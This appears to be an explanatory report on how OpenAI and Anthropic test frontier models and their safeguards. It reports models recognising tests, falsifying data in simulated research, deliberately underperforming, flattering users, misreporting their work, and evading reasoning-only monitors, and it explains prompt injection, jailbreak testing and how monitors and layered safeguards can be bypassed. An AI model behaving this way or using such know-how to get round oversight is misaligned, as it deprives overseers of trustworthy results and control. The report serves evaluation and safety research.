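The argument also depends on the listed routes to catastrophe, now eight, covering enough of the danger. thezvi doubts that they do, because Anthropic chose the list and then designed its answers with the list in mind. The threat model also centres on deliberate harm, while much of the trouble at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face breach was incidental damage by agents pursuing a task. Anthropic can reply that no list could be complete and that these are the worst routes its staff could think of. That is a fair defence of the list as a research tool, but it gives less support to the conclusion that little danger lies outside the list.

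These steps gave a rating of very low for the risk on the listed routes, but Anthropic raised its rating to low because of added uncertainty. It kept that rating for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness weakens almost all of this evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous hidden tendency. If the assessment would catch 90% of such models and never flags a safe one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would catch only 20%, because most dangerous models would recognise the tests and behave well, the same clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

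Models' ability to recognise tests is a widespread problem. UK AISI found that every model in one set of tests could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of three scenarios in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. The company explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that it was being tested, and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real emergency. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than its predecessor on most measures but mentioned significantly more often that it was being tested.

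How often Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness depended on the setting. It did so in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original work was 0.76%. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of runs in its own scenarios at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort.

In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Because of the awareness rates and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

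These figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always write down its awareness of tests, so the true rates may be higher. Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may be careless about harm it believes is imaginary. UK AISI could not rule out this explanation for Astra's simulated attacks. It added that in earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before overstepping.

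OpenAI looks for a narrower problem that it calls oversight gaming, in which a model's reasoning about how it will be graded appears to lead to its good behaviour. The company recommends treating affected results much like those of a test whose answers the model saw in training. Its method relies on another model's interpretation of the written reasoning, so it cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

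### Deliberate underperformance and trust in low scores

OpenAI found that Astra can underperform in tests undetected when instructed to. This matters most for conclusions that depend on low scores. Underperforming cannot produce a working browser attack, so the finding does not affect OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is Critical for hacking. But the conclusions that Astra falls short of Critical for biology and of High for self-improvement need separate evidence that Astra was not underperforming.

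Anthropic gave three reasons for trusting Opus 4's low scores on complex tasks. Training had pushed the model hard to perform well, so it would have had difficulty underperforming on purpose. It would have gained little by looking unreliable, because people give an unreliable model less work and less access. And its abilities fitted a gradual trend across earlier models.

These reasons offer more assurance about general ability than about a few dangerous skills, since a model could do excellent work every day and still deliberately underperform on one biology test. The trend argument would also be weaker for a model that had jumped ahead of its predecessors.

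UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. It had earlier found no such sabotage by Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7, but warned that those two models might have behaved differently because they recognised the test.

### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

OpenAI makes a reasonable case that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It built the blocked-command and warning tests after Astra finished training. It says it did not create training exercises to match the planted-shortcut test, although its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra also did better in the simulated coding work, where it still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested.

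The models' reasoning in the shortcut test offers some further support. Sol sometimes reasoned about how the trap had been built, yet attacked it more than half the time. Astra's reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether the problem was meant to be impossible. This suggests that recognising a trap is not enough to produce good behaviour.

The sceptical case starts from the pattern of Astra's scores. Its failures fell to zero where the violation was obvious and sure to be noticed, as with the blocked command, the planted shortcut and the message board, but only partway in less clear situations, such as the workplace warnings and the coding tasks. A model that had learned to avoid getting caught would produce this pattern, but so would one that had learned to respect clear rules and still misjudged unclear ones. Training that penalises the cheating it detects could produce either model.

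Critics made a similar objection well before Astra. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist doubted that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous but said its system card added little to that confidence, because a card for a deceptive model might have looked much the same. thezvi adds that evaluation awareness makes tests least reliable in the cases that matter most, since a dangerously misaligned model has the strongest reason to behave well under test. Anthropic maintains in its August report that awareness only partially undermines its assessments, citing stress tests of its methods and the many opportunities for misalignment to appear during training, testing and internal use. But after models misbehaved in hacking tests over the summer, Anthropic described the field as "unsettled science".

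The replayed coding tasks came from real work and still produced visible failures, so they support the view that Astra causes less trouble than Sol in daily use. The zeros are weaker evidence about rare situations in which a model could do great damage and expect to get away with it, because no test can fully reproduce such a situation.

For now, much of the reassurance comes from models' limited capabilities rather than from the tests. Redwood Research questions Anthropic's premise that its April assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. But it does not consider the current assessments critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the tests find. Both that assumption and the tests become less reliable as models become more capable. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic already expected that models in the relatively near future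 might be able to deliberately subvert many of its alignment assessments.

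## How are everyday harms to users tested?

Everyday harms are those an ordinary user might encounter in a chat or while an agent works for them. A model might explain how to commit a crime, respond badly to a suicidal person, encourage someone to depend on it emotionally, favour one political side, or state something false. An agent might obey an instruction a stranger has hidden in a web page. Developers test for all these harms, but the results matter less when few people will use the model. Anthropic moved its tests of ordinary conversation to an appendix of the Mythos Preview card for that reason.

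### How a score is built

OpenAI tests each model on conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use. A grader, usually another AI model, checks whether the responses and actions break OpenAI's policies. The safe completion rate is the share that do not. OpenAI runs older models on the same conversations for comparison, and reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model could score perfectly on such a test by refusing everything. Developers therefore add a second set of requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, and count how many the model refuses. Both of Anthropic's sets cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tests the model first without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), and then with the one used on claude.ai, its chat service, which includes safety guidance.

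| Model and setting | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, no system prompt | 97.71% | 0.40% |
| Sonnet 5, no system prompt | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 4.6 on claude.ai | 98.29% | 0.99% |
| Sonnet 5 on claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% |

Without the system prompt, Sonnet 5 was slightly worse than its predecessor on both counts. The main cause was its advice on illegal drugs, which was meant to reduce harm but sometimes included specific doses. The system prompt largely fixed this, but Sonnet 5 then refused more than twice as many harmless requests, a drawback that testing only harmful requests would have missed.

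A grader that works through a checklist tends to favor long answers, because they have more chances to satisfy an item. To correct for this on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. Sol's score fell by about as much, to 60.5, so longer answers don't explain Astra's lead.

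Tests of political bias also use paired prompts. Anthropic gives the model matching requests from opposing political sides and compares the responses. Mythos Preview was even-handed in 94.5% of cases, according to *Section 8*, hugobowne's summary of the card's appendix. The score measures only whether the model treats both sides alike, so a model that misled both equally could still score well.

### Why the error rates do not describe ordinary use

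OpenAI built its main benchmark from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is as hard as those in the test, and a model fails 10% of the hard ones and 0.01% of the rest. The model would fail 10% of the test but only about 0.02% of users' conversations. OpenAI also runs the benchmark without the outer safeguards that protect users in practice, which widens the gap between test and real-world failure rates.

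Choosing cases this way also favours the new model. If a developer collects an old model's mistakes and puts the same questions to both models, a new model that makes different mistakes will score higher even if it is no better overall. One of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy is especially prone to this problem because it uses conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error, and counts how often each model repeats that error. Astra repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than Sol. OpenAI also counts errors of any kind, which is fairer, although the questions still come from subjects where earlier models were weak. Astra made substantially fewer errors by this measure too.

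Other tests check for false statements about the model's own work. OpenAI gave the models tasks that needed a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and checked whether the final answer disclosed this. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol's answers left this out ten times as often as Astra's. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, such as false claims to have checked something, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

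On factual questions, a model can also decline to answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Counting only correct answers would have shown an improvement, but its net score, which penalizes wrong answers, was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

### Long conversations about self-harm

Anthropic sorts its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm into three groups. Some messages show clear risk, such as a request for methods from someone in crisis. Others are harmless, such as questions about prevention research, and the rest are ambiguous, such as fiction or indirect signs of distress. Recent models do very well on the risky messages, but long conversations are much harder for them.

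For the longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a person, what that person wants and how they will try to get it. Another Claude model then plays the person. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

| Model | Single risky messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65% | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
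| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

A model can fail a conversation without encouraging suicide. Sonnet 5 sometimes suggested physical substitutes for self-harm that Anthropic considers potentially harmful. It could also do better at remembering an early sign of distress, such as a lost job, later in the conversation. But it offered crisis resources sooner than Sonnet 4.6 and was less likely to present itself as an alternative to a crisis line.

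The margins of error are wide. Sonnet 5 scored 11 points below Sonnet 4.6 without the system prompt, and Anthropic reports that the difference is not statistically significant. If the margins are ordinary 95% confidence intervals, Sonnet 5's score comes from about 90 conversations. A test of that size can miss a real decline in how well a model responds to suicidal people.

Scores can also change because the test has changed. Mythos Preview passed 94% of these conversations in April, according to *Section 8*, but 70% in the table Anthropic published in June. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests.

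OpenAI also simulates long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, but it reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. For the same behaviour, this gives higher figures than counting safe conversations would. If 98% of messages were safe and failures were independent, only about 67% of conversations with 20 such messages would be safe throughout. Comparing the two companies' percentages would therefore be misleading even if their simulated users were identical.

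### Children and teenagers

The two companies test different things under similar headings. OpenAI has teenage users, and tests whether the model applies stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. For example, the model should refuse romantic roleplay with these users and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI switched on its protections for teenagers for these tests, but not for its main benchmark.

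Anthropic allows only adults on claude.ai, so its child-safety tests mainly concern people who might use the model to harm children. Without the claude.ai system prompt, Sonnet 5 handled 99.95% of single harmful requests safely but behaved appropriately throughout only 88% of longer conversations. It occasionally gave information related to grooming when offered a harmless-sounding explanation. The system prompt raised the conversation score to 96%. Sonnet 4.6, however, had scored lower with the system prompt (85%) than without it (92%), so a developer has to test each model together with its system prompt.

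### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads for its user. An email may, for example, contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool output as other places where attackers can hide instructions. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions.

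OpenAI generates attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find them. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and, by OpenAI's later figures, 0.21% of the time against Astra. As TechRepublic points out, these rates are not the probability of a real breach. An attacker must also get the malicious instruction in front of an agent that has access to something worth stealing or damaging.

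OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks in training, so part of the improvement may be resistance to those particular attacks. As a check, Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems withstand attacks, ran 1,810 attacks selected from its contests. These used hidden instructions to try to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The improvement is roughly threefold, compared with about eighteenfold on OpenAI's test, although the two tests measure success differently.

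If attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^15. Astra's result of 8.5% would then imply a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt, and Sol's 27% would imply about 2.1%.

Neither assumption holds, because scenarios differ and attempts are not independent. An agent may be easy to fool in one task and almost impossible to fool in another. In the extreme case, attacks would succeed on the first attempt in 8.5% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest, so the average success rate for a single attempt would be 8.5%, not 0.6%. Attacks that use the same trick also tend to succeed or fail together, and a real attacker can learn from each failure and improve the next attempt.

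OpenAI's chart also shows results for one and ten attempts, which are a better guide than the calculation. The figure for 15 attempts is still the most relevant to a determined attacker, who can plant many versions of an instruction.

### Can a bad result stop a release?

Most cards compare a new model's everyday-harm scores with the previous model's but do not state a score at which the company would hold the new model back. OpenAI says it tests models without outer safeguards to make sure their behaviour meets "our safety bar", but it gives no number for that bar. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on these tests. It released Fable 5.1 after finding that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

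Comparing the two models on the same questions with the same grader is more informative than either score alone. A fixed pass mark would also lose its meaning each time the developer made the test harder. But, as with the risk ratings Anthropic gives in words, small declines could add up over several models without any one model failing.

Bad test results can lead to changes. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some ways at conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by rewriting the claude.ai system prompt, and left changes in training for later models. The new prompt was a quick way to protect people on claude.ai, but businesses that build products on the model write their own instructions, so their users may not get the same protection.

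Anthropic has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for the threshold's second tier on a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they also mean that a score in the worrying range did not settle whether the model had reached that tier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains of a similar problem in Anthropic's newest biology tests, where readers need to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

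### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI explained how this had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy.

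The update did well in OpenAI's tests before release and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

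By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

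Comparing the new model with the previous one did not protect users here, because they preferred the new version. User approval is poor evidence of safety when the harm comes from pleasing users. The missing test also mattered, and OpenAI has since partly filled that gap with the emotional-reliance conversations in the Astra card. The promise to act on qualitative evidence is harder for outsiders to check, because a card built around scores has little room for a tester's impression that something is wrong. Anthropic added a section of staff impressions to the Mythos Preview card, reasoning that formal tests often miss the subtler parts of a model's character. Staff picked the excerpts because they were striking or amusing, so the excerpts can alert readers to a problem but can't show how common it is.

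## How do developers judge whether safeguards are strong enough?

Once a developer treats a model as able to help with weapons or serious hacking, its case for releasing the model depends on the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several layers of safeguards, test them before release by attacking them, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither company publishes a numerical limit for acceptable risk.

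### The layers, from the model outwards

The innermost layer is the model's own refusal training, which can vary in strictness. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI can switch Astra to a setting that refuses most dual-use hacking requests.

Some classifiers monitor the text of a conversation, and others monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. When the internal activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, OpenAI's system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. Internal activity differs from model to model, so OpenAI has to train new internal-activity classifiers for each one.

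Fast classifiers can detect that a conversation is about viruses or software flaws, but most such conversations are harmless. OpenAI therefore passes flagged conversations to a second model, which reasons about whether the answer falls into a prohibited category and blocks it if so.

Account enforcement lets developers act on a user's behavior across multiple requests. If someone repeatedly seeks help that OpenAI's policy forbids, the company can review the account and restrict, suspend or ban it. A business that serves many people through OpenAI's interface can attach an identifier to each user, so OpenAI can act against one without cutting off the rest. Developers do use account enforcement in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse.

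Trusted access relaxes some of these layers for vetted users. Defenders use demonstration attacks to confirm that a flaw is real, and OpenAI's programme for defenders raises Astra's completion rate for these attacks from 2.4% to 92%. Safety for these users depends much more on vetting and account security, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account protection.

An outsider might also use hidden instructions to hijack an agent belonging to a user with relaxed filters. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks this route is extremely unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. It reasons that a reliable way to hijack such agents would also provide free computing for ordinary work, so people already have a strong motive to develop one, yet apparently nobody has succeeded on a large scale.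 This is somewhat reassuring, but a weapons-maker might need to hijack only one agent.

The outermost layer of safeguards protects the model's weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the other safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, whom Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop. Anthropic lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave its systems, but it withholds its caveats on six of them without saying which six. It also expects theft to become more tempting as it closes the easier routes to an unrestricted model. thezvi considers this level of protection inadequate for a company whose unreleased models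 may be the best in the world.

### When layers multiply

If three layers of safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous attempts and fail independently, one in a thousand attempts gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the other two, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 1% of attempts use a trick that beats all three layers, and the rest face independent layers as before. Then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, of attempts get through, which is eleven times as many as with full independence. Testing each layer separately would hardly reveal the problem, because each would still stop about 89% of attempts rather than 90%, so a developer has to attack all three layers together.

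OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and its later checks so that these layers are less likely to share weaknesses. This should help, but the layers still enforce policies written by the same company. If those policies omit a dangerous kind of request, every layer may let it through.

Adding a reviewing model behind a classifier reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful cases through. OpenAI's system blocks an answer only if a fast classifier flags the conversation and the reviewing model then agrees. If each step independently catches 95% of harmful cases, the two together catch about 90%. OpenAI partly makes up for this loss by using several fast classifiers and sending the reviewing model any conversation that at least one of them flags.

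### How OpenAI attacked Astra's safeguards

OpenAI began with the disasters that the safeguards must prevent. For hacking, it considered a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. The hacking scenarios also have to allow for a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. For biology, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It keeps these secret but showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

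OpenAI then retried known jailbreaks, varied them systematically, and ran automated searches for new ones. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful attack on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting browser flaws. The searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them.

One part of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for more than eight days. The estimate covers the computing used by Astra but not by the attacking models. The testers could often see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which gave them a large advantage over a real attacker with the same computing power. But GPU-hours measure only the amount of testing, and even extensive testing can miss a weakness.

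Four private red-teaming companies also attacked the safeguards and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a serious jailbreak, defined as one that unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model competent enough to carry it out. The competence requirement is sensible because a confused model is of little use to an attacker. Still, the result doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks, and OpenAI doesn't report how many hours or attempts the testing involved.

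| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely, model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused, model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks refused, model alone | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Hacking jailbreaks refused, model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| SecureBio's requests marked for refusal, refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio's harmless requests, allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

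The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI chose prompts that its attacking models had generated to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so those are a fairer test of whether the improvement carries over to new attacks.

SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards in place, and 17.1% of the requests it had marked for refusal still received a substantive answer. This result appears weaker than OpenAI's own figure of 99.8%, but the two are not directly comparable because the tests used different questions and may have set different thresholds for refusal. The 17.1% is also not the share of requests that produced dangerous help, since SecureBio noted when testing Sol that a model's answers can vary widely in risk. The effect on legitimate users is clearer, as Astra refused nearly five times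 as many harmless requests as Sol.

OpenAI worries less about any single answer than about persistence, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. As an illustration, if an attacker needs ten different answers and each request has an independent 17.1% chance of success, the chance of getting all ten at the first try is about two in a hundred million. An attacker who kept retrying would eventually succeed, but only after about 48 refusals on average. Account enforcement should detect that many refusals on such a subject, so refusals protect people partly by allowing time for enforcement to act. This works less well if the attacker spreads the requests over several accounts.

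### Monitoring customers' agents

An agent can also do harm that its user never requested. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for customers, based on the one it uses internally. The monitor checks the agent's reasoning, actions and conversation for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission. If it detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to let the agent continue.

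The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. Its coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. When requests lack a lasting identifier, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the steps or stop the agent automatically. OpenAI does not run the monitor on one interface because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

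OpenAI has good evidence that monitors should check actions as well as reasoning. It instructed Astra to attack a planted target and measured how often a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught the attack. The monitor caught every successful attack when Astra did not know about it, but substantially fewer when OpenAI merely mentioned that the monitor existed. Some of the successful attacks after that mention contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack, but the attacks were blatant. In subtler sabotage tasks, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

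Customers may struggle to do this monitoring themselves. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing during long simulated hacking tasks.

Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. OpenAI kept its promise not to retain data for customers with that arrangement, so it can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. Anthropic made the opposite choice when it released Fable 5 and now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company promises not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several attacks made through customers' compromised accounts only by comparing requests in this way, but expects some heavily regulated customers to leave.

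### What "sufficient" means without a number

OpenAI's leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for a public launch. The card does not give an attacker success rate at which leadership would have judged them insufficient.

A numerical threshold for safeguards would be hard to verify. Suppose that 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt to misuse a model, and that a company will tolerate one success every ten years. Its safeguards would have to stop 9,999 attempts out of 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to make about 30,000 independent, realistic attempts with no successes. They would also need to know how many people will try and how skilled they are.

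Anthropic uses a more practical standard based on the attacker's effort. Its main concern is the universal jailbreak, which it described in a 2025 safeguards report as a technique that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. The company doubts that anyone can rule these out completely, so it aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

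An outside bug bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. If discoveries occur randomly at a constant average rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 330 hours. Ten people working full time would put in 330 hours in less than a week. The true rate could be far lower, but the bounty alone can't establish that.

The result also depends on who tests the safeguards. UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief test, and thezvi concludes from the August risk report that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human bounty entry in all 24 comparisons, across eight questions and three generations of the company's biological weapons classifiers.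 The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Safeguards may therefore be much easier to break with AI than human testing suggests.

A company could still publish limits for what it can measure, such as the minimum effort a strong automated attacker should need to get past the safeguards, or the maximum time it should take to detect a successful attack. Outsiders could then tell whether a new model's safeguards met a standard or only improved on the last model's.

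### Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request, the system sends it to an older, less capable Claude model, which at launch was Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on large numbers of Claude's answers. Anthropic tells users when a request has been rerouted, and said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

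The design makes false alarms less disruptive. A scientist whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though from a weaker model, so Anthropic can set the classifiers to flag much more than it could if every flag led to a refusal. Harmful requests that are flagged also reach the weaker model, Opus 4.8, and its own safeguards must then block them. Even if those safeguards fail, the user gets no more help with anything dangerous than Opus 4.8 would have given anyway, so the remaining danger comes from requests the classifiers miss.

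One of Anthropic's charts can give a more favorable impression of the safeguards. It shows Fable 5 making no progress on a set of hacking tests, but in those tests Anthropic blocked flagged requests outright instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and did not try to evade the classifiers. In a test that did include evasion attempts, an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message hacking requests, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreaks. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short, simple hacking task and could rewind the conversation when blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, though the attacker sometimes succeeded.

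Anthropic initially sent most biology requests made to Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 instead, because it was no longer certain that blocking only a narrow set of questions about weapons, as it had before, was enough for a model so capable at scientific work. It later revised the classifiers, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that dual-use requests, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, except through trusted access.

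A distilled copy of a model could inherit its dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Besides using the classifier, Anthropic shows users only summaries of the model's reasoning and has another model paraphrase some of the text the model writes between actions. Models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, according to ai.rud.is, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

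Fable 5's most disputed limit covers requests that would help someone build a leading AI model, for example by setting up the first stage of training, connecting large numbers of chips for it, or designing the chips. Anthropic argues that helping other developers could lead sooner to systems as risky as its own but with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic wants to avoid helping the companies most willing to break those terms.

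The same limit also protects Anthropic's business, and the company calls it a "competitive use" safeguard in one of the card's section headings. Anthropic also says it is uncertain how severe the risk is. That makes the limit harder to justify than the weapons filters, where the danger doesn't depend on whether the user is a competitor. But a company that believes rapid AI progress is dangerous would have reason to impose such a limit even if it had no competitors.

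Anthropic changed the limit on 11 June, two days after the launch. The original version was a different kind of safeguard from Fable 5's others, and Anthropic had discussed concerns about its effect on the model's welfare. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, as they do for hacking and biology, so Fable 5 still does not help with them.

### The eleven-month gap

A well-tested safeguard is little use if it is switched off. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, according to the August risk report, as covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

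The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so no dangerous request on these platforms could alert anyone. Blocking stops a harmful answer and logging lets staff find the requests later, but the two were not independent layers of protection because one setting could disable both.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a relatively unskilled attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026. That month, an outside tip also revealed that a few contractors on these platforms had obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to several models, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview without the biological filters.

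To find out whether anyone had exploited the classifier gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent in the raw transcripts. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clear misuse.

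Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it thinks building a weapon would take weeks of sustained help. thezvi doubts this reasoning, since an attacker stuck on one problem might need only one good answer. The transcript review is stronger evidence, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous conversations.

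In February, Anthropic rated the danger from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. Because of the discovery, it now says the rating should have been low, and it thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. This may help explain why the company rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low" in April but the risk from Fable 5.1 "low" in September.

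A small gap in coverage can matter more than how well safeguards work where they apply. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of the attempts they cover, but 5% of attempts bypass them. Then almost 6% of attempts succeed (0.95 × 1% + 5%), instead of 1% with full coverage. Improving the classifiers from 99% to 99.9% would only lower this to about 5.1%. thezvi similarly argues that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them.

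Jailbreak testing cannot find such a gap, because testers attack the safeguards where they are running. A developer also needs to list every route to the model and regularly check that the safeguards work on each one, for example by sending test messages that should trigger an alarm. Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would look for the same problem. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

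### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers run on the developer's computers, so if a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run it without classifiers, monitoring or account checks. Refusal training comes with the model, but users can remove it with further training. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies or fix weaknesses in them. Developers assessing a downloadable model therefore have to consider what a skilled attacker could turn it into, both at release and for years afterwards.

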